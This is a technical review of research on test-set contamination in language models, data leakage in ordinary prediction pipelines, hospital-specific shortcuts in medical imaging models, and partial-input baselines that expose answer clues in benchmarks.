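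Temperature and solution length greatly affected how much leakage helped. A model reciting a memorised solution has to produce every token correctly. With a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. Raising the temperature lowers the chance of getting each token right. For the largest model with 316 copies, going from temperature 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

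Recitation can also become more secure as it goes on, since each correct token helps to identify the next. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at position t in a solution as E + A × t^(−α), with values of E and α specific to each model and number of copies. The probability of completing a solution of T tokens is then roughly

P(T) = exp[−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)]

If E is well above zero, this probability shrinks exponentially with the solution's length. If E is close to zero and α is below 1, it still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If α is above 1, the chance of an error falls so quickly along the solution that P levels off above zero, and the model can recite solutions of any length. This happened only with heavy contamination.

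Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that testers could vary the temperature to detect leakage. In their experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models and about two in lightly contaminated ones. The difference is clear, but those models had almost no mathematical ability. In a model that can solve some of the problems and has memorised others, a moderate drop would be hard to interpret.

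### How much later training erases

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of computing power, so "five times Chinchilla" means about 100 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer and colleagues' main experiment uses the 20-token ratio. Many developers train on many more tokens, partly because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

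Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, studied what this extra text does to a leak. They combined questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, held out 10,000, and inserted others with their correct answers 4, 12, 36 or 144 times at random places in the training text. Each group had the same mix of benchmarks. These are the results for models trained on the Chinchilla amount:

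| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Without leakage, a thirteenfold increase in model size raised scores by ten points. Putting twelve copies of the test questions in the training data raised even the smallest model's score by more than that, and it scored higher on those questions than the largest model did on held-out ones. If only one of two models has trained on the test, comparing their scores can rank them in the wrong order.

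These effects shrank as the amount of training text grew. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies spread through training added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text (two Chinchillas) and had no detectable effect at 15 Chinchillas. To see why, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions only during the second Chinchilla and then continued training on fresh text. After one more Chinchilla, the model still did better on every group of inserted questions than on the held-out questions. After five more, that advantage was gone for every group, even the questions with 144 copies. When the researchers instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped shrinking before it reached zero, so forgetting required new text as well as more training.

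The timing of the copies also mattered. Among questions inserted at random throughout training, the effect was smallest when the copies happened to come early and largest when they were spread evenly, not when they were bunched towards the end. This is worrying for public benchmarks, whose questions can appear on many unrelated web pages.

The comparison with held-out questions assumes that leaking one question does not help with another, which was not true of Opoku and Banahene's planted arithmetic items. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all seven benchmarks and removed them, then compared a heavily contaminated model with a clean one on 10,000 questions that neither had trained on. The models scored 42.2% and 41.9% respectively, so spillover was negligible. In *Train Once, Answer All*, however, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a partly trained model on the answers to ARC-Easy,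 a set of school science questions, and its accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points.

Bordt and Pawelczyk also repeated the contamination experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on seven times the Chinchilla amount of data. Four copies of a question spread through training still added about one point, and 144 copies added 19. When questions were inserted only early on, the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant after further training on five times the Chinchilla amount, so "completely forgotten" is too strong as a general description.

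They also found a significant effect for questions with four early copies but not for those with 12 or 36. More copies should not have less effect, so the researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed to begin with. If so, difficulty is again a confounder because the groups were imperfectly matched. Singh's paired design avoids this problem but requires training two adapters.

To test larger models, Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of each of four benchmarks into the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, whose original training data is public. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, leaving no significant effect on two benchmarks and about two points on the others. OLMo-1B lost its gain in the same way but over fewer tokens. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters, and the two declines matched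 when the researchers allowed it 5.9 times as many tokens.

Part of the explanation may be weight decay, a routine step that slightly shrinks all of a model's weights at each update. A change made at step t₁ survives to step t₂ only in the proportion

w = Π (1 − γᵢλ), for i from t₁ + 1 to t₂

where γ is the learning rate (the size of each update) and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, about 5% of a change is left after 100,000 steps. In the 124-million-parameter model, stronger decay made forgetting faster, and the leak always faded at least as fast as the formula predicts. Applying it to published training settings, Bordt and colleagues conclude that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. This is a rough guide, since an early change can affect later ones even after its direct contribution has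 gone. It also gives no reason to expect that Llama has forgotten test items from the last part of its training.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on up to 16 times the Chinchilla amount of data. Fresh text improved predictions of the MATH solutions in clean models and worsened them in contaminated ones. They measured loss, so the result does not show how quickly the number of solved problems would fall.

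### Leaks that resurface after pretraining

Most people use models that have gone through post-training after pretraining. Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, where it writes its own answers and training rewards the better ones.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that post-training can bring back the effect of leaked test items after it seems to have disappeared. They continued pretraining four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test items from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of programming problems. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply, then fell back to about the level of the clean ones. They then trained both versions on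 the benchmarks' official training sets, which contain no test items. After this, the two versions' scores differed by more than two points in nearly every comparison, and by about four points at most.

After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models' extra advantage was limited to the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on two related tests: GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems, and HumanEval, a separate programming test. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that these gains came from a combination of high-quality problems and familiarity with the exact test prompt, which is a matter of format rather than mathematics. The gaps are also small, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs, so the results are weak evidence that reinforcement learning turned leaked answers into real skill.

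Schaeffer and colleagues' fine-tuning results seem to point the other way. After fine-tuning on MATH's training set, their models that had trained on more than ten copies of the test predicted its solutions less well than before. Fine-tuning did improve most of the contaminated models' predictions on altered versions of the problems, so they were apparently learning some mathematics while losing the memorised solutions.

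Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies estimate different things. Kocyigit and Yildirim estimate the gap between a contaminated model and a clean one after both have had the same fine-tuning, while Schaeffer and colleagues estimate how fine-tuning changes a single model. The doses also differ. Kocyigit and Yildirim used five copies of the test material, and at fewer than ten copies, fine-tuning also improved the predictions of Schaeffer and colleagues' models. Together, the studies suggest that fine-tuning brings out the effects of a small leak and overwrites those of a large one, although nobody has varied the dose and measured the accuracy gap in the same experiment.

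The effect of a leak during post-training has less time to fade. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on either 15,000 clean examples or a slightly smaller set that included three copies of six benchmarks. The average score was 42.5% with the clean examples and 53.3% with the leaked ones. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, fine-tuning on the leaked set led to a score of 44.5%, compared with 37.5% for fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples. On AMC23, another mathematics benchmark, the leak made no difference.

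Leaks during reinforcement learning could work differently, because the model need not train on the text of a solution. The final answer is enough to decide the reward. Kocyigit and Yildirim kept test items out of this stage, so their experiment doesn't measure that effect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer indirect evidence of how reinforcement learning interacts with earlier leaks. Other researchers had reported large gains from reinforcement learning with little or no outside feedback. Wu and colleagues point out that these gains appeared mainly in Qwen2.5 models on well-known mathematics benchmarks and seldom in Llama models, and attribute this to test items in Qwen's pretraining data. They inferred the exposure rather than assigning it, and the two model families differ in many other ways.

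### Whether a leak survives rewording

Audits that reword the questions, such as Opoku and Banahene's, miss any benefit from leakage that carries over to the new wording. Two experiments that tested how much carries over had conflicting results.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their contaminated models on MATH problems that were reworded but kept their numbers, and on problems where only the numbers changed. Accuracy was between 0% and 0.04% on both, even with 316 copies of the test in the training data. In LeakScale, by contrast, rewording the task hardly changed the effect. Renaming data fields or database tables roughly halved it in two cases and left it intact in the other two.

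The difference is probably due in large part to what leaked. All three wordings of a LeakScale task contain the same key, and half of the training examples gave only the key, the four options and the correct value, without the task. An adapter that had learned to look up the key could ignore everything else, so rewording the task left the useful cue in place. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had learned long passages of text, and changing a problem's wording removed the cue that led them to reproduce the passage. Real benchmarks contain both kinds of item. A question about the year of a treaty will still name the treaty however someone rewords it, so the leaked fact stays useful, whereas a geometry problem has no such label.

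Differences in model size could also explain the contrast between the studies. Singh used models with 7 and 31 billion parameters, at least twenty times the size of Schaeffer and colleagues' largest, and bigger models may be better at recognising a familiar question in new words. Bordt and colleagues cite this as a reason for leaking only exact copies into the training data of their own small models. They point to a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters gained more than 20 points on a benchmark after training on rephrased versions of its questions.

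The scoring also matters, because a slight preference for the right value raises the score in a four-way choice, while a MATH problem counts as solved only if the model's final answer is correct. Weak memories could therefore leave MATH accuracy at zero. Separating these explanations would require leaking facts and worked solutions into the same large model and scoring both in the same way.

Training on reworded test items can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to the leaked answers. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) trained GPT-2 Large, an older and much smaller model, on original, rewritten and reformatted test items. Most of these versions raised its scores on summarisation tests. But training on an equal number of similar items from outside the test often helped just as much, so the model may mainly have been learning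 the task. Yang's result could include some of the same benefit, but LeakScale's effect does not, because both adapters were trained on the same kind of task.

An audit that subtracts a model's score on reworded problems from its score on the originals can recover nearly all of a leak's effect or almost none of it. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, this subtraction would give almost exactly the benefit of the leak, because the reworded score returned to the clean level. In LeakScale, after exposure, Gemma scored 35.67% on the SQL tasks in their original wording and 35.57% on the reworded tasks, so an auditor would have reported a leakage effect of 0.1 points when the true effect was 10.66. A stable score after rewording is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked.

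### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in these experiments is the 31-billion-parameter Gemma, and Singh trained only an adapter for it. Frontier models are much larger, and leaks could affect them either more or less.

With the amount of training text held fixed, leaks inflate larger models' scores more. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on 7 billion tokens, four copies of the test material added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite a translation experiment by Kocyigit and others, in which leaked test sentences inflated the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model more than those of a 1-billion-parameter model. But larger models usually train on more text, which dilutes a leak. The match between the two OLMo models suggests that fading depends on the amount of later text per parameter. If this holds at 70 billion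 parameters, a leak in the first half of Llama 3 70B's training had more opportunity to fade than one in the last tenth. The earlier leak was followed by more than five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and the later one by about that amount at most. In Bordt and colleagues' small model, every leak was still visible after the Chinchilla-optimal amount of later text.

Test material is therefore the greatest concern late in training, although even then a large amount of other text seems to reduce its effect. The developers of *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French and English models, deliberately included benchmark test sets in the last 100 billion tokens of training for an 8-billion-parameter model. Its scores rose only to roughly the level of leading comparable models, a smaller gain than the developers had expected. They think the other text kept the model from fitting the test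 items too closely.

Strong models also have less to gain from a leak, which can raise a score only through items the model would otherwise get wrong. A model that can already solve 90% of a benchmark can gain at most 10 points. Most of the models in these experiments started near zero or near chance, so their scores could rise much further. Among frontier models, leaks should therefore distort scores most on hard benchmarks, where unaided scores are still low.

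Developers could measure the effect of contamination directly, with little change to the model's overall performance. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran their contamination experiment alongside nine others in a single training run. Together, the ten experiments changed 1.8% of the training text, and the model scored 55.15% on held-out benchmark questions, against 55.51% for a comparison model trained without them. A frontier developer could write a few thousand new test items, choose how often and at what stages to insert a random half of them into the training data, and compare the model's scores on the two halves at the end of training. The result would apply to the model people use and reflect its size, training data and post-training.

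## Leakage experiments on ordinary prediction datasets

Pretraining a language model takes too much compute to repeat for every kind of leak. In conventional machine learning, where a small model predicts one outcome from a table of data, researchers can rerun the whole process with and without each leak, so their experiments cover many more kinds of leakage.

These faults are common in published research. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan's online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One review on the list found problems in 156 of 171 papers on law. The list can't show what share of all papers have leaks, because it includes only reviews that found errors.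 Kapoor and Narayanan also reran prominent studies in which complex models had predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. After they corrected the leaks, the complex models did not do substantively better.

### Five kinds of leakage

Suppose a researcher wants to predict which patients will die during a hospital stay. Her table has one row per admission, a column for each feature (age, blood pressure and so on) and a label that records whether the patient died. She trains a model on some rows and tests it on the rest. She could leak information in at least five ways:

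- She preprocesses all the data together. If she fills in missing blood pressures with the average over every patient, the average includes the test patients.
- She tries several models on the test rows and reports the best score.
- Copies of the same row end up in both the training set and the test set.
- One of the features encodes the outcome, such as a billing code for brain death.
- The model uses information from the future, such as a blood test from day five in a prediction meant for day one.

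Most studies of these faults measure performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In this example, AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### The same pipeline with and without the fault

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran 29 experiments on a collection of 2,047 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The median dataset had 1,901 rows and 18 features. Most of the experiments used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows into five parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other four. The clean and leaky versions used the same division and the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so the estimand for each dataset is simply

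ΔAUC = AUC(leaky) − AUC(clean)

Both terms are observable, so there is no missing counterfactual to estimate.

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, used the same paired design on a smaller scale. Five faults, eight datasets, three types of model and five random splits gave 600 comparisons. The two studies agree closely where they overlap:

| Fault | Average ΔAUC, Roth | Average ΔAUC, Sharma |
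|---|---|---|
| Rescaling features on all the data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling in missing values on all the data | – | −0.001 |
| Selecting features on all the data | 0.001 (few features), 0.018 (many) | 0.019 |
| Target encoding on all the data | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Duplicate rows | 0.013 to 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Choosing the best of ten model configurations on the test set | 0.040 | – |

Preprocessing before the split, which textbooks warn about most prominently, had almost no effect. In nine of Roth's conditions, which included rescaling, removing outliers and compressing the features, it never raised AUC by more than 0.005. A chain of three such steps lowered AUC by 0.007. Sharma points out that earlier theoretical work found cases where preprocessing without labels biases a test, in either direction, so these results apply to the particular operations tested.

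Sharma's averages come from only eight datasets, and the effects varied widely among them. Target encoding added 0.098 to the AUC on a survey about extramarital affairs and almost nothing on a wine dataset where the clean AUC was already 0.997. The feature-selection result also depends on the design, because Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset so that the selection step could pick spurious features.

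### Why some faults matter more than others

The size of each effect depends on how much information about the test labels leaks and how well the model can use it. Rescaling uses the test patients' features but not their outcomes, and each patient contributes little to an average over 1,900 rows. According to Roth, the bias is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of rows.

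Target encoding replaces a category with its average outcome. If the category is a patient's home town, and a town has two patients, one of them in the test set, half of the town's value comes from the label the model is supposed to predict. Sharma tested this with a random category unrelated to the outcome, so any gain had to come from the leak. For logistic regression, the gain was 0.059 with about two rows per category, 0.029 with five, 0.012 with ten and 0.006 with fifty. Up to ten rows, the gain was roughly proportional to the weight of a single label in the average. This pattern is better evidence for the mechanism than the average effect alone.

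Choosing a model by its test score works through luck. Ten equally good models will get slightly different scores on the same test, and the best of those scores will probably be too high. The error grows slowly with the number of attempts and shrinks as the test gets larger. When Roth retrained random forests (averages of many decision trees) with K different seeds and kept the best score, the average gain closely followed

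ΔAUC = 0.0055 + 0.0046 × ln K

The formula gives a gain of 0.016 for ten seeds and 0.026 for a hundred. Logistic regression gained nothing, because it produces the same model whatever the seed. A separate experiment with ten seeds gave a much larger gain of 0.045, so the size of the seed effect is less certain than the formula suggests.

Roth's figure of 0.040 for choosing among ten configurations is harder to interpret. The clean version used a randomly chosen configuration, so the difference includes both luck and the real advantage of picking a better model. To separate them, Roth assumed that the gain from picking seeds is pure luck. On that assumption, luck accounts for 88% of the gain with 2,000 rows and 10% with 10,000. On large datasets, then, most of the gain comes from picking a better model and should not be called leakage.

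With only one configuration to choose from, the selection effect should be zero, but Roth found an average of −0.021, with a positive difference on only 20% of datasets. Roth attributes this to noise, but a result that consistent over 2,047 datasets is unlikely to be noise, so the two versions probably differed in some other way too. Similarly, the measured gain was 0.013 whether there were 11 algorithms to choose from or only one. The direction of the selection effect is well supported, but I would not rely on its exact size.

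Duplicates raise scores most when a model can memorise single rows. Of the six algorithms Roth tested with 10% duplication, an unrestricted decision tree, which can isolate one patient, was the most affected relative to the variation between datasets. Naive Bayes, which only summarises each feature within each class, was the least affected. Across all the memorisation experiments, the average effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.073. Sharma found that duplicates raised AUC by 0.026 for random forests and 0.007 for logistic regression. Leaked feature selection raised it by only 0.007 for random forests but 0.025 for logistic regression, perhaps because a forest can ignore many useless features. The effect of each fault therefore depends on the model, so readers can't correct a published score by subtracting a fixed amount.

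Dataset size also matters. When the same datasets were shrunk to different sizes, the effect of copying rows from the rarer class before the split fell from 0.247 with 50 rows to 0.069 with 2,000. Roth concludes from a regression over seven experiments that size explains almost nothing once the type of fault is known, but the regression is a less direct test.

The effects are also not additive. When Roth combined four faults, the combined effect in the median dataset was only 3% of the sum of the separate effects. Roth attributes this to a ceiling set by the largest effect. That can't fully explain the 3% figure, because the largest of four effects is always at least a quarter of their sum.

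### Outcomes and future information among the features

A feature that encodes the outcome can produce a high score even when no other feature predicts it. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) simulated datasets whose features had no relation to the outcome. A clean pipeline scored an AUC of about 0.50, which is chance level. Adding a noisy copy of the outcome as a feature raised the AUC to 0.99, and adding the average outcome for each patient's group of records raised it to about 0.72. Korkmaz warns against using these results as a universal ranking of leaks, since the size of each effect depends on how the simulation builds the leak.

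Diagnostic billing codes can leak the outcome into a hospital prediction model, because the hospital finalises them only after the patient has left. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used these codes alone to predict deaths in hospital, with data from 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. Their models reached AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976, and the strongest predictors included codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Of 92 published studies that used this family of databases to predict events during the same admission, 37 had used such codes, although the documentation warns against it. The experiment does not measure how much the leak improved the predictions, because some codes, such as those for diabetes, describe conditions that doctors would already have known about. Estimating the improvement would require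 a second model restricted to what was known at the time of prediction.

Roth did make such a comparison for leakage across time. Ordinary cross-validation mixes old and new rows, so a model can be trained on next year's data and tested on this year's. Roth compared this with training only on the past, keeping the training sets the same size so that the amount of data could not explain the difference. The leak added 0.023 on average across 14 datasets with genuine dates, but nothing on 92 currency datasets, where past data should help little. The 0.023 average is rough because it depends heavily on one credit card fraud dataset, where the effect was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on the full data.

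### Models that learned the hospital

A test can mislead even when no test row or label has leaked. In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

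Recognising the hospital could help the model a lot in predicting pneumonia labels. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, and ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough to identify its source. The hospital is a confounder because it affects both how an image looks and how likely the image is to have a pneumonia label.

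Zech and colleagues then intervened. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
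| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on test images from the hospitals it was trained on. This is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a shortcut, because the experimenters set the association themselves. The drop in its score on the Indiana images is less certain, since only 39 of them showed pneumonia.

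The problem recurred during the pandemic. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models for detecting COVID-19 lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The problem also affects pathology, where general-purpose models turn images of tissue into features for later use. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every model it tested strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) recounts that the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy for nine of the ten models.

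Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, tested whether such clues affect diagnosis. They trained models to tell two lung cancers apart, first without any images from one centre and then with that centre's images of only one of the cancers. For one network, adding these images raised the error rate on the centre's other cancer from 10% to 57%. With the cancers swapped, it rose only from 63% to 70%. The model seems to have linked the look of the centre's images with the one cancer it had seen there. But the extra images also made that cancer more common in the training data, which could have biased the model towards that diagnosis for every centre. Testing on the other centres would have helped to separate the two explanations.

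Developers can now make models' features depend less on which medical centre an image came from. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. The index measures how far biology outweighs the medical centre in a model's features. Before fine-tuning, one model's features grouped lymph-node images by centre, regardless of whether they contained cancer. Afterwards, they grouped the images by whether they contained cancer, even though the fine-tuning had used no images from those centres. Filiot and colleagues work for the company that released the improved models, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports gains for every model it tested.

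### What carries over to language models

Roth leaves open whether the results extend to text, and Sharma's experiments exclude leaks during pretraining. Picking the best of several scores should still inflate results for language models. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, each of which would get 60% of an unlimited set of items right. On a benchmark of 200 items, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would average about 65%. With 10,000 items, it would average less than 61%. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same items, so the actual inflation would be smaller. Companies that publish only their best leaderboard entry benefit from the same effect.

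The memorisation results also fit the language-model experiments, in which larger models gained more from the same number of leaked copies. However, the effect sizes do not carry over to language models. Roth and Sharma put duplicates into small training sets and tested the models straight away, so the effect of the leaks had no time to fade, and an AUC difference of 0.02 does not correspond to any particular number of points on a mathematics benchmark.

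The preprocessing results don't show that test questions without answers are harmless in training data. Rescaling keeps only each feature's average and spread, but a language model can memorise the whole question and may learn the answer from elsewhere in its training data.

The X-ray studies suggest that keeping a test set secret may not expose a model's shortcuts. If the same people write all of a benchmark's items in the same way, the secret items will contain the same artifacts as the public ones, and a model that relies on those artifacts will do well on both. Zech and colleagues found the shortcut by testing at another hospital and by changing how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. For a language benchmark, this would mean testing on items from a different source, or editing the items so that the suspected clue no longer predicts the answer.

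## Experiments that remove or change parts of the question

Before researchers can edit a clue out of a benchmark, they need to know which clue to suspect. The easiest way to find out is to hide part of every item and see whether a model can still answer.

### Hiding the premise

A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of each item, such as a reading comprehension question without its passage. It should do no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. If it does better, that part of the item predicts the answer, and a model with the full item could also score well without doing the intended task.

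The best-known early results come from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, then decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label would get 34.3%, and about 53% on MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts.

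The workers' habits explain much of this. To contradict a caption quickly, many of them used a word like "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write something the caption entailed, they replaced "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, often because the worker had invented a purpose for what people in the photo were doing. The instructions may also have contributed, since their sample entailment used the words "animals" and "outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment in the finished dataset. Such traces of how people wrote the items are called annotation artifacts.

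Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that used both sentences. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where workers wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. The gain was zero on three of the five datasets where people judged ready-made pairs.

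Gururangan and colleagues also divided the SNLI test items into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But difficulty could be a confounder here too. An item that depends on a dog being an animal is easy both for the classifier and for a model that uses both sentences properly.

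### Hiding the question

Multiple-choice options can also reveal the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without the question, then tested it on new items. The last column below gives the share of items the model would have to get right without guessing to reach its score, if it guessed on the rest.

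| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only, after training | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (image also hidden) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

The answer options in MMLU-Pro reveal more about the correct answer than those in MMLU do. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options make the right one easier to spot.

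Without the training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so benchmark builders who just prompt a model can miss many of the clues. This seems to have happened with GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of the older benchmark HellaSwag. Without the question, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better, with 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

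Stronger models need no special training to answer many multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC's school science questions. Some of this success may reflect real ability, because the models often guessed the missing question in their written reasoning and then answered it. When models did this on ARC and picked the right option, the guessed question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they picked a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out leakage. A model's written reasoning also may not show how it reached its answer.

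*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports that models given the full item are much more accurate on the items they can also answer from the options alone. This pattern would appear even if no model took a shortcut, because a model that is strong in a subject will be better both at reconstructing a missing question and at answering it. The result therefore doesn't show that models use the same clues with and without the question.

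### Hiding the image

Many newer benchmarks ask questions about images, which researchers can also withhold. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images and without telling them anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They also tended to describe the missing images confidently and in detail.

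The 70–80% figure overstates how much the text reveals, because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scored 80% with the images and guessed without them would still keep 62.5% of its accuracy. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, also reports the chance level. Commercial models averaged about 72.7% with the image and 51.5% without it, so they kept 71% of their accuracy. Guessing would have scored 25.9%, so they kept 55% of their advantage over chance.

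Other benchmarks depend more on their images. In *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45.2% to 20.4%. On a set of chest X-ray questions in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model scored 55.3%, only slightly better than the 52.0% from always answering "no". Three models that used the images scored between 58.2% and 68.8%.

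A model that uses images may still lose little accuracy when they are removed. *PathoJev* (2026) describes two pathology models with almost identical scores on the benchmark PathVQA, 94.6% for the smaller and 95.1% for the larger. Without images, the smaller model fell to 62.1% and the larger one only to 86.2%. If the text and the image are each enough to answer a question, removing either one changes little, whichever the model was using. The drop in accuracy therefore measures what the image adds to the text for a particular model, and a model that answers better from text alone will have a smaller drop.

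The average drop also combines changes in both directions. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, measures the share of questions a model gets right only with the image (p₁₀), only without it (p₀₁) and both ways (p₁₁). The net effect of the image is p₁₀ − p₀₁. A net effect of five points could mean that the image corrected 5% of the answers and made none wrong, or that it corrected 20% and made 15% wrong. Models specialised for medicine got most of their score from questions they answered correctly both ways. When the answer options appeared only inside the image, these models scored at chance. The second result is better evidence that they made little use of images, because those questions could not be answered from the text alone.

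Asadi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions it beat the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of ReXVQA's questions must therefore predict their answers very well. This result does not show how the frontier models reached their answers, because they did not have this training.

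Scores without images also depend on the instructions. GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and instructed to guess. Benchmark builders who screen questions with such a prompt may keep some that a model can answer without the image.

### Why filtering is not enough

An obvious remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer from part of the input. Asadi and colleagues' B-Clean procedure removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with five options per question, it removed 77% of the questions.

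If three models each guessed independently among five options, all three would be wrong on about 51% (0.8³) of the questions. The filter would discard the other 49% by chance, even if the text contained no clues.

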